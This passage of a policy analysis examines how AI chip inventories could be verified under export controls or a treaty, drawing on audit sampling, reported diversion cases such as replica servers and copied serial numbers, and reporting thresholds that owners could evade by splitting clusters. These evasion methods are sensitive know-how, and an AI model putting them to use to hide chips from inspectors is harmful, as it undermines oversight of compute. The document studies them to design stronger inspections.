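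In the usual account of the fraud, the auditors attended counts at only a few stores and told the company in advance which ones, so managers could keep those stores full and assign the false stock to the others. The auditors should have kept their choice of stores secret. If half the stores had inflated stock, unannounced counts at three random stores would have had an 88% chance of including at least one of them, whereas announced counts at 100 stores might have found nothing.

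The salad oil fraud collapsed in 1963. Allied Crude Vegetable Oil had borrowed heavily against warehouse receipts for oil in storage tanks in New Jersey. Many of the tanks reportedly held mostly water with some oil on top, and workers are said to have pumped the same oil from tank to tank ahead of the inspectors. The lenders' receipts, like the McKesson letters, were only as reliable as the checks behind them. Those checks lacked a test of what lay below the surface and a way to stop the oil from moving between measurements. Reading the label on a chip's housing has the first of these weaknesses, because it does not test what is inside.

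### How far the comparison holds

An auditor has a contract with the company and can withhold a clean opinion if the company restricts access. Investors and lenders expect a clean opinion, so most companies have good reason to cooperate. But McKesson's auditors still accepted limits. They agreed not to inspect the stock and, at the president's request, did not write to customers. A state has more bargaining power than a drug wholesaler, and it controls the visas, roads and police that inspectors depend on. Inspectors can report a refusal of access, but whether the state faces consequences depends on other governments.

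Courts can also punish dishonest managers and negligent auditors. A state that diverts chips may face sanctions or the end of an agreement, but probably no court could enforce a judgment against it.

The two professions also make different assumptions about honesty. The 1939 rule stated that company staff were honest "with few exceptions", and that auditors should rely on the client's integrity unless something made them suspicious. It also stated that examining every transaction to rule out fraud would be too expensive.

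This trust reduces the number of checks. An appendix to the PCAOB sampling standard offers a rough model for planning:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing a serious error. IR is the risk that such an error arises, CR the risk that the company's controls miss it, and AP the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it. TD is the highest risk of the sample missing it that keeps the overall risk within AR. With AR at 5%, IR at 100%, CR at 50% and AP at 30%, TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%.

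Accepting a 33% risk of missing a 1% diversion, rather than a 5% risk, reduces the number of checks from 299 to 110. But part of this reduction comes from relying on the owner's own controls, which offer no protection if the owner is the one cheating. Setting control risk (CR) to 100%, which assumes those controls catch nothing, raises the number to 179. Chip inspectors should therefore be wary of copying typical audit sample sizes, even when they use the same formula.

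### Private auditors as chip inspectors

Accredited private firms could carry out some chip counts. The earlier proposal for private export auditors was likewise meant to ease a shortage of government inspectors. Matching serial numbers to a list is close to ordinary audit work, but attestation and searching for replica servers are not, so a chip audit team would also need hardware engineers. Accountants in 1939 insisted that they were not experts in materials. After the McKesson fraud, Time reported, the distiller Schenley hired consulting engineers to verify its $44 million of whiskey because its directors didn't expect accountants to know much about it.

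The main objection is that an auditor whom the owner chooses and pays has a reason to overlook problems, since a strict auditor may lose the client. Supporters can reply that someone else could choose the auditor. In 1939, the American Institute of Accountants noted that some companies had their directors or shareholders appoint the auditor to limit management's influence. A chip inspectorate could go further by assigning auditors to sites at random, paying them from a fee charged to all owners, and repeating some of their visits.

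Repeating a random 5% of visits would give about a 64% chance of revisiting at least one of 20 sites where an auditor had covered up shortages. For a single false report, the chance would be only 5%, so under the earlier deterrence formula the penalty would have to exceed 19 times the bribe, even if every repeat visit exposed the lie. Losing accreditation might cost a large firm that much, but perhaps not a small one with a single client. The repeat visits would also have to happen before the owner could bring the chips back.

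These safeguards seem adequate for routine checks on companies that buy exported chips, because the exporting country can make the audit a condition of sale and stop further deliveries if an owner refuses. They are much weaker when the suspected cheater is a government, because a local audit firm needs that government's permission to operate and the firm's staff live under that government's laws. Under a treaty, private auditors could help owners prepare accurate lists, but inspectors who answer to the other parties should draw the sample and check the chips themselves.

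## What happened when AI chips were checked in the field

Server makers, Nvidia and the US Commerce Department have all sent people to check whether AI servers were where the buyers said they were. These checks were meant to enforce US export controls, not a treaty, and most of the known cases involve companies in Southeast Asia. Where details are public, the problem was usually that the checks were poor rather than too few. The alleged diversions in these cases were so large that a handful of good checks would probably have exposed them.

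### Spot checks by Supermicro and Dell

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China. Nvidia doesn't usually sell directly to the final customer, so it asked Supermicro and Dell, which build its chips into servers, to visit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had their servers, according to Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up*.

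Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that Supermicro's recent inspections had not caught them. A person close to Supermicro said that some customers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought onto other servers. OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China* adds that in some cases the operating system also reported a false serial number, so reading the number electronically would not have revealed the substitution.

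These accounts come from unnamed sources, and smugglers may exaggerate their success. Supermicro replied that it follows US export rules and investigates when it learns of unlicensed exports of its products. Dell said it may end its relationship with partners who break the rules. Neither reply included the number of customers visited or of servers that inspectors couldn't find.

The copied numbers belonged to servers, which is a good reason for a declared inventory to list every chip. Attestation would then show that the chips in a relabeled server were not the ones listed.

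### Replica servers in a warehouse

The most detailed account of a faked inspection is in an indictment that US prosecutors filed on 17 March 2026 and unsealed two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). It charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the men sold servers to a front company in Southeast Asia and that most of the servers then went to China.

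The sales were worth about $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that this would have bought about 80,000 chips, but notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025.

The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that when Supermicro's own staff scheduled the first inspection, the conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of replica servers that didn't work. They allegedly used the same replicas when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the warehouse, by which time the real servers were already in China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the officer.

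According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Prosecutors say that a company auditor who should have been at a separate inspection was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment paid for by the front company.

The warehouse made the deception easier, because stored servers must be set up before attestation. But the inspector would have needed to set up only a few. If every server was a replica, connecting any one of them to power would have exposed the scheme. If only half were replicas, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one.

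Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that Chang has not appeared in court and that Sun is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three men. After an independent review, it said in August that its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme.

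Sun's plea settles his own guilt on those four counts, but it doesn't prove every detail of the indictment or establish that Liaw or Chang took part. Because of the plea, the account of the replicas deserves more weight than an anonymous report, but no trial has tested it yet.

### Megaspeed's imports and its installed chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI quotes both figures and takes the difference of 50,000 chips as the number allegedly missing.

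That is 37% of the imports. If inspectors had drawn just seven serial numbers at random from the suppliers' sales records and asked to see those chips, they would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

The gap doesn't show that anyone sent the chips to China. Bloomberg's import figure runs to November 2025, and chips that arrived after Nvidia compiled its catalogue would appear to be missing. Some chips may also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. In its model, Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China, but assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case did.

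Megaspeed denied wrongdoing on 23 December 2025. It said that institutions including BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026, The Business Times asked the ministry whether it had made such checks, which sites they had covered and what they had found. The ministry had not replied by the time the newspaper published *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*.

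US officials have confirmed one visit. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
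| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers make an on-site end-use check and interview the chief executive |
| After the check | The Department of Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

The statement omits which premises the agents visited, how much notice Megaspeed had, how many servers they examined and what they found. Singaporean officers took part, so the check was presumably in Singapore, but the reported gap concerns data centers in Malaysia. If so, the visit could have revealed a lot about the company's records and managers, but very little about which chips were in the Malaysian racks.

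On 10 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said his government had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, because it had seen no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law. Three days later, the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, and that the company "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Singaporean authorities also suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere.

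Later that month, the United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so BIS will normally refuse licenses to supply them with controlled goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any diversion occurred. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. The accusation that the company diverted chips therefore remains unproven.

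Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle much of the dispute if the firm matched every chip's serial number to the suppliers' sales records and tested the chips by attestation. If the firm only checked for chips on a list Megaspeed wrote, it could find every one and still leave 50,000 chips unexplained. Because Megaspeed chose and pays the firm, US or Malaysian officials should repeat part of the count.

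The census may also have to be done quickly. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne, a large data-center operator, cut ties with Speedmatrix in December because of the US listing. If Speedmatrix has to move servers out of DayOne's buildings, anyone who wants to know what was there would need to record the serial numbers before the move.

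### A rack traced back from Shanghai

In another case, a rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data center. Its builder, Gigabyte, looked up the serial numbers and found in its records that it had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample unit, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said that it had the required export permits and a signed promise from the customer not to resell to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer, which it didn't name, for an explanation.

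The paperwork for the sale was in order, so a review of export documents at the time would probably have found nothing wrong. Asking to see the rack in Malaysia could have revealed a problem, but whoever asked would have had to know that the customer owned it. On 30 November, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers so the authorities could monitor the chips. Malaysia apparently had no complete list of owners to sample from.

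An inspection at installation can also come too early, because even a perfect check that day can't show where the chips will be a month later. Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker called William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its tally of alleged smuggling, which leaves out attempts that are known to have failed, so the visit apparently didn't stop the deal.

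### Which checks would have exposed each deception

The next table compares the reported deceptions with four possible checks. It assumes that the reports and allegations are accurate.

| Deception | Powering on a unit | Attestation | Inspector's own random choice | Verified credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied serial number on another working server | No | Yes | Only if the sample also includes that server's real number | No |
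| False number reported by a server's software | No | Yes | No | No |
| Non-working replicas | Yes | Yes | Not if every unit is a replica | No |
| Defendant posing as a law-firm assistant | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chips sold to an owner but absent from its sites | No | No | Yes, if drawn from the seller's records | No |

Attestation is the only one of the four that exposes all three kinds of false server, provided the inspector disconnects the server from outside networks. Even a small sample would probably catch someone who had emptied a whole warehouse. If about a quarter of the servers are fakes, an inspector who has time to set up and attest ten randomly chosen servers has a 95% chance of finding a fake.

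Powering on a unit is a good fallback when attestation isn't possible. It would have exposed the alleged replicas, but a cheaper working server with a copied label would pass. A diverter who learned that inspectors were powering on servers would presumably buy better substitutes.

Random sampling works only with a suitable list. The inspector in the warehouse could have chosen servers at random and still seen only replicas. A random sample of the chips on Megaspeed's premises would miss the reported gap, so inspectors would have to draw the sample from the suppliers' sales data.

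Checking credentials would have removed an impostor from the inspection, but the replicas still wouldn't have worked. Credential checks also don't protect against a real employee who lies. Inspectors should therefore use them to decide whose explanations to consider, not as evidence about the chips.

The four checks work only if the auditor actually visits the site. The time-stamped photographs that Avellar and Grunewald recommend would make it harder to report a visit that never happened. Sending two inspectors from different organizations would also help, since a diverter would have to distract or bribe both. The Supermicro allegations make this seem worth the expense, because the auditors worked for a company whose co-founder was allegedly part of the scheme.

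Advance notice can also undermine an inspection. Customers in the 2024 spot checks reportedly prepared when they expected a visit, and the conspirators in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared the replicas before both inspections. A surprise visit would have given them less time, but surprise is less effective once a diverter has a warehouse full of finished replicas.

### End-use checks by the US government

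The Commerce officer's visit to the warehouse and the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed were end-use checks, in which BIS confirms that exported goods have gone to the declared buyer for the declared purpose. CNAS reports roughly 1,000 such checks for 2021. About 900 of them took place after the goods had shipped and could have shown whether the goods were still where they should be.

Those checks covered every kind of good that BIS controls, from machine tools to electronics, and took place before October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips as a class. The figure therefore roughly indicates how many visits BIS could make at the time, but not how often visits to AI data centers find a problem.

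The New York Times found from trade records that Speedmatrix alone received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. One visit per shipment would have used up a fifth of the 2021 total of visits.

However, BIS could detect a large diversion by checking only a sample of shipments. If 20 of 200 shipments had been diverted, checking 20 at random would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them, and would take only 2% of the 2021 total. This is feasible for the few largest importers but would be much harder for the many small resellers.

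Even a complete record of results could give a misleading picture of how often buyers break the rules. BIS tries to choose high-risk shipments, so the share of its checks that find a violation should be higher than the share of all buyers who break the rules. But officers would also record a warehouse of convincing replicas as a successful check. Statistics on end-use checks would be far more useful if BIS reported how it selected the sites, how its officers identified the goods, and how many sites they could not get into.

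### Why these cases give no detection rate

These cases do not show how often inspections of AI chips fail, because the public learns about a deceived inspector only when the deception later comes to light. The record leaves out diverters who passed an inspection and never attracted further attention. It also leaves out those who gave up because an inspection was coming, or whose supplier quietly canceled an order after a visit.

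Reporters at The Information could find the smugglers they interviewed because those smugglers were free to talk, and smugglers who are free to talk are more likely to have passed their inspections. The fact that all five succeeded is therefore weak evidence of how many smugglers the spot checks caught.

Even without this bias, there are too few cases. If three randomly chosen diverters had all passed inspection, each inspection could still have had up to a 63% chance of detecting diversion.

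The total amount of diversion is just as uncertain. The joint statement says that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026), the head of BIS has said he fears the smuggling his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 diverted shipments in trade records and considers its findings almost certainly an underestimate. Those shipments were worth about $13.4 million in all, or about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro indictment.

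Epoch AI tried to estimate total chip diversion, including cases that have not come to light. The allegations it listed add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It assumed that the share of diversion that comes to light is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, a share of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and 10% would imply 2.8 million. After also allowing for false allegations and using evidence from the Chinese resale market, Epoch AI estimated a total of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

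The 25% is an assumption about the share of smuggling that journalists, customs officers, informants and prosecutors together uncover over several years. It should not be used in the formulas for planning inspections, which require the probability that a single check exposes a substitute. None of these cases provides that probability.

BIS could begin to measure it by testing its officers on servers that include known fakes. It could also reserve some end-use checks for randomly chosen buyers and publish all the results, including those that found no problems. If 299 randomly chosen buyers passed a check that reliably exposed substitutes, BIS could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all buyers had diverted enough chips for the check to detect.

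## Small data centers and reporting thresholds

Inspectors can randomly sample only the chip owners they know about, and most agreements would probably have a reporting threshold that excuses the smallest owners from declaring anything. Statisticians call leaving out the smallest units "cut-off sampling". For example, a statistics office might survey every firm with more than ten employees and ignore the rest, because they add little to the total.

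Firms rarely stay small to avoid a survey, but an owner who wants to hide chips has a good reason to keep them at sites below the reporting threshold. A 95% detection probability then applies only to the declared sites, and the probability of detecting chips missing from exempt sites is zero, however large the sample.

### How chips are spread over sites

Most of the public data comes from Epoch AI. Its older database, *GPU clusters*, lists more than 500 clusters and supercomputers but covers only 10 to 20% of the world's performance. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a power demand of 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI believes the database is broadly representative, but says that companies and sectors report unevenly. It now recommends a newer database about data centers instead.

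The newer database started with the largest sites. In November 2025, it covered 13 large US data centers with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI added many sites in between, so the increase in share doesn't show that chips have become more concentrated.

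*Largest AI Data Center* explains that most of these figures are estimated from a site's peak power capacity and the efficiency of the chips its owner is likely to use, although a few sites, including Colossus, have disclosed their chip numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers identify cooling equipment in satellite images and fill in details from building permits. This works for a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, but not for a few racks in a university basement, which have no cooling plant that a satellite could pick out.

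Small data centers are therefore mostly missing. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites, ranging from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. At Colossus's 1.5 kW per chip, a 50 MW site would hold about 33,000 chips, while a site with 1,000 chips would need only 1.5 MW. National registers could fill this gap. Malaysia's plan to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use would be a start if it applies to small sites.

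### What each threshold would leave out

Without data on small sites, any calculation of what a threshold covers needs an invented distribution. The distribution below assumes a world stock of 20 million chips. Its top row uses Epoch AI's 86 sites and their 44% share, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Chips at each site | Sites | Average chips per site | Total chips | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
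| Epoch AI's 86 sites | 86 | 102,000 | 8.8 million | 44% |
| Other sites with 10,000 or more | 200 | 25,000 | 5 million | 25% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 3.6 million | 18% |
| 100 to 999 | 6,000 | 300 | 1.8 million | 9% |
| 16 to 99 | 16,000 | 40 | 640,000 | 3.2% |
| Fewer than 16 | 20,000 | 8 | 160,000 | 0.8% |

The top row is probably a little too high, because 44% is a share of computing power and the largest sites tend to have newer, stronger chips.

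The next table applies four possible thresholds to this distribution. For the last column, inspectors draw enough chips at random from all the declared lists to have a 95% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips, and then visit every site where a drawn chip should be.

| Threshold | Sites that must declare | Share of chips covered | Chips left out | Sites to visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 286 | 69% | 6.2 million | 286 |
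| 1,000 chips | about 1,500 | 87% | 2.6 million | about 1,000 |
| 100 chips | about 7,500 | 96% | 800,000 | about 1,500 |
| 16 chips | about 23,500 | 99.2% | 160,000 | about 1,700 |

Lowering the reporting threshold from 1,000 chips to 16 multiplies the number of declaring sites by 16 but increases the number of visits by only about 70%, because small sites hold so few chips that a random draw rarely selects them. Most of the extra work would therefore fall on the owners filing declarations.

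With a reporting threshold of 1,000 chips, a state could get 10,000 chips for a secret cluster by taking 0.4% of the chips at exempt sites. With a threshold of 16 chips, it would have to take 6% of the chips at exempt sites and draw on at least 667 sites.

These results depend heavily on the invented rows. If the 11.2 million chips outside Epoch AI's 86 sites were divided equally among the next four size groups, a 1,000-chip line would leave out 28% of all chips instead of 13%, and a 100-chip line would leave out 14% instead of 4%. Negotiators should try to find out how many chips are at small sites before choosing a line. A one-time survey of server sellers' customers might be enough.

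### Thresholds in US rules

US export rules and drafts contain several size limits, but these count different things, and none requires site owners to file a chip inventory.

| Rule or draft | Limit | Approximate number of H100s | What counts toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | Chips sent to one recipient in a calendar year |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | 10 MW | 6,700 | The data center's power |
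| Draft, March 2026, lower tier | 1,000 GB300-class chips | 3,400 | One order |
| Draft, March 2026, upper tier | 200,000 GB300-class chips | 680,000 | One order |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 758 | Computing power provided to companies from China and certain other countries |

TPP, or total processing performance, is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each number (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit of 12 million. The same limit is equivalent to only 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. The table's conversion of 10 MW assumes Colossus's power use per chip.

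A limit on computing power therefore covers ever smaller clusters as chips improve, while a limit on the number of chips lets owners hold more computing power each year. A 1,000-chip threshold would exempt a site with 999 B300s, which would have as much computing power as 3,400 H100s. The 128 second-hand V100s described earlier have about as much as 16 H100s. A threshold in TPP would treat both sites more sensibly, provided that someone updates it when the chips needed for a dangerous cluster change.

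Under the March draft, orders of up to 1,000 chips would go through a simplified process, and larger orders would need a license. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reports that buyers of 200,000 or more might have to accept on-site inspections and invest in American data centers. A 200,000-chip threshold would exempt nearly every buyer from inspection. By the hypothetical distribution, even the average site in Epoch AI's database holds about half that many chips, though a large company might order for several sites at once.

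### The November 2026 rule

The November rule looks much stricter, but it counts only some of a site's chips. A foreign data center with 100,000 chips stays under the limit if it rents none of them to companies based in the restricted countries. National Law Review also points out that chips in US data centers fall outside the rule, because nobody has exported them.

A site can cross the limit without receiving any new hardware. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a foreign data center starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company, its owner or operator may need permission from BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Computing power used only for recommending products or content is exempt if the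 supplier reports it to BIS. To tell whether a site had crossed the limit or qualified for this exemption, an inspector would need records of its customers and how they used the chips, as well as a chip count.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the rule took effect when BIS issued it on 16 November. Law firms say it took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register. Data centers that already provide more than the limit to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to get a license.

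The limit could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly authorizes every part of the rule. An international agreement could borrow the rule's method for measuring linked sites, but its drafters should not assume that the 12 million figure will last.

### Splitting a cluster to stay below the line

An owner with 10,000 chips could avoid a 1,000-chip reporting threshold by dividing them among 11 sites. With a 100-chip threshold and servers that hold eight chips each, the owner would need 105 sites. With a 16-chip threshold, each site could have only one server, so the owner would need 1,250. Finding power and staff for 11 small sites would be inconvenient, but finding them for 1,250 would be a large undertaking that many people would know about.

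Limits on orders are easier to get around. A buyer could divide a 10,000-chip purchase into ten orders of 1,000, unless the seller or the government adds them up. The AI Diffusion Rule prevented this by counting everything a recipient received in a calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). But a buyer with 20 front companies could have received about 34,000 H100s a year without a license if nobody noticed that the companies were connected. A single recipient could also have used one year's allowance in December and the next in January.

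One remedy is to count all of an owner's sites together, so that a company with 40 sites of 500 chips each would have to declare all 20,000 chips. A precedent is the Data Center VEU program, which limited the share of computing power that some operators could place abroad. It counted chips owned by the operator "and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the text on CustomsMobile. This rule prevents a company from avoiding declaration by splitting its chips among subsidiaries, but it fails if the nominal owners look unrelated, which a state that directs many owners could easily arrange.

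The November rule instead adds up sites that work together. Holland & Knight describes linked data centers as separate sites whose network connections, physical or digital, let them operate as a single pool. Katten says they also share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". This definition would cover 11 small sites training one model, even if each had a different owner.

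It is hard to prove that two data centers are linked. Almost every data center is connected to the internet, and inspectors can't tell from a rack of servers which other sites it works with. Two sites could also operate separately during a visit and start sharing work the next day. If inspectors treated any copying of data as a link, they would count ordinary backup sites as linked. They would probably need contracts, customer accounts and records of how much data the sites exchange. Katten advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each group of related customers across linked sites, and those records could also help inspectors.

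Counting chips by owner and counting them by linked group fail in different circumstances, so an agreement should use both. A site would have to declare its chips if either its owner's total or its linked group's total exceeded the threshold. The owner's total is easier to check, so inspectors could start there and investigate links when several small sites shared a customer, a supplier or an unusually fast connection.

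### Light checks of exempt sites

Inspectors can't draw a random sample of exempt sites unless they have a list of them. An agreement could therefore require a full inventory above one threshold and a short registration above a lower one. The registration might consist of an address, the owner's name and the approximate number of chips.

Under the hypothetical distribution, a full-inventory threshold of 1,000 chips and a registration threshold of 16 would produce a list of 22,000 small sites. During a light visit, an inspector would count the servers, attest a few chips, and ask who owns them, who uses them and where the network connections lead.

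If inspectors visited 300 of the 22,000 sites at random, they would have a 14% chance of reaching at least one of the 11 sites in the split cluster. If they made all 300 visits to the 6,000 sites with between 100 and 999 chips, the chance would rise to 43%. But the owner could respond by splitting the cluster across 105 sites with 96 chips or fewer, which the inspectors would never visit. Moving 50 of the 300 visits to these smaller sites would give a 28% chance of reaching at least one of the 105, while the chance of reaching at least one of the 11 larger sites would fall only from 43% to 37%.

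Visiting one of the cluster's sites would not be enough to detect the cluster, because each site would have about as many chips as it had registered. The inspector would also have to discover that the site was part of something bigger. Visits are better at exposing a site that has registered 300 chips and holds 10,000, because an inspector would notice the difference at once. However, 250 visits among 6,000 sites have only about a 4% chance of including any given site of this kind.

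Light checks are therefore a weak deterrent to a state with one well-hidden cluster. They are more useful for measuring how many small owners report wrong numbers, which takes only a few hundred random visits.

Remote checks would make larger samples affordable. Inspectors could ask an exempt owner to have a few chips perform attestation over the internet, or to mail one in, as CNAS proposed. These methods can confirm that the owner still has certain chips, but they can't show how many others are in the building.

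### Universities, small firms and distributed training

A low threshold would bring in many owners who pose little risk. Lowering the full-inventory threshold from 1,000 chips to 16 would add about 22,000 sites to the hypothetical regime. If owners filed two declarations a year for each site and spent four hours on each declaration, they would spend 176,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 100 full-time employees. A yearly registration that took 15 minutes per site would take them 5,500 hours in total.

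Small owners would probably also make more mistakes. A university laboratory with 24 chips may have no equipment database, and a graduate student might move a server to another room without telling anyone. Under a zero-acceptance plan, inspectors would spend much of their time on such discrepancies.

Exempting small data centers from reporting is reasonable if a dangerous training run requires thousands of chips in one place. In ordinary training, chips exchange results every few seconds or faster, so they need very fast connections and usually have to be close together. Distributed training loosens this requirement because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes.

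For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the changes might come to 200 GB, which would take a little under three minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. That is far too slow for exchanges every few seconds, but an hourly exchange would take less than 5% of the time. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

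Each site also needs enough memory for its copy of the model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. One server with eight H100s could therefore hold a model with about 40 billion parameters, while a site with 96 H100s could hold one with about 480 billion. A 16-chip threshold would obstruct distributed training of large models much more than a 100-chip threshold. Such training would still be possible, because newer chips have more memory and developers can spread one copy over several sites if they accept slower training.

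For now, a full-inventory threshold of about 100 chips, counted by owner and across linked sites, looks like a better compromise than one of 16. In the hypothetical distribution, it covers 96% of chips with a third as many declaring sites. Registration should still start at 16 chips, since it is a small burden on owners and would give inspectors a list of smaller sites if distributed training improved enough to justify a lower threshold. The agreement could let the inspectorate lower the full-inventory threshold itself, because negotiating a new one might take longer than it would take owners to move their chips to smaller sites.

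## Published estimates of the inspectors and money needed

Three papers from 2023 estimated how much work it would take to inspect AI chips by sampling. All three use a 90% detection target and versions of the logarithmic formula, but their totals range from a few hundred checks a year to more than half a million.

| Paper | What inspectors want to detect | Chips in the pool | Checks a year | Staff or cost |
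|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 10,000 smuggled chips, within six months | 1 million | about 460 | 33 staff, $10.9 million |
| CNAS | 10,000 smuggled chips, within six months | 10 million | about 5,000 | 33 staff, $11.8 million |
| Shavit | A training run of about 10^25 operations, within 30 days of its end | 10 million | about 232,000 | 232 inspectors |
| Baker | A violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year | 2.5 billion | 58,000 to 580,000 | A burden similar to that of nuclear inspections |

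### Mailing in chips for $11 million a year

Under the CNAS proposal, BIS would keep a registry of exported chips and draw serial numbers from it every two weeks. The owners would mail the selected chips to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering, confirm from the package receipt that it came from the expected place, and send it back within a day or two.

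CNAS estimated that there were 1 million exported controlled chips in 2023, and chose 10,000 as the size of a large training cluster. Such a cluster would hold 1% of the chips, so a 90% chance of detection takes 229 random checks (ln 0.1 / ln 0.99). To keep that chance in every six-month period, BIS would have to draw a sample twice a year, for a total of about 460 checks. CNAS turned this into a rule of thumb that BIS should inspect one chip in 2,000 each year.

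That rule holds only if the goal is to detect 10,000 missing chips. In the same paper, CNAS argues that smuggling into China should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year. If smugglers took 500 of the 1 million chips, a sample of 229 would have only an 11% chance of including at least one of them.

Nearly all of the program's cost is fixed. Three staff in a central office and one in each of the 30 field offices cost $9.9 million a year, at $300,000 per person. Cameras and scanners add $120,000, and a reserve of 100 chips to lend to owners adds $800,000. Each check costs another $200, so making ten times as many checks raises the total by only 8%.

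With 500 checks a year, each field officer would inspect about 17 chips, at an average cost of nearly $22,000 per chip. CNAS therefore suggests starting with a pilot that uses existing end-use-check staff and costs less than $1 million. The full program could handle 30,000 checks a year. CNAS estimates its cost at $10 million to $12 million, but by its own figures a year at full capacity would cost $16.8 million.

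### Why training runs take more checks

Under the Shavit proposal, inspectors would also read the activity records saved on each chip, looking for a forbidden training run. The number of checks needed in each monitoring period is

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's main example |
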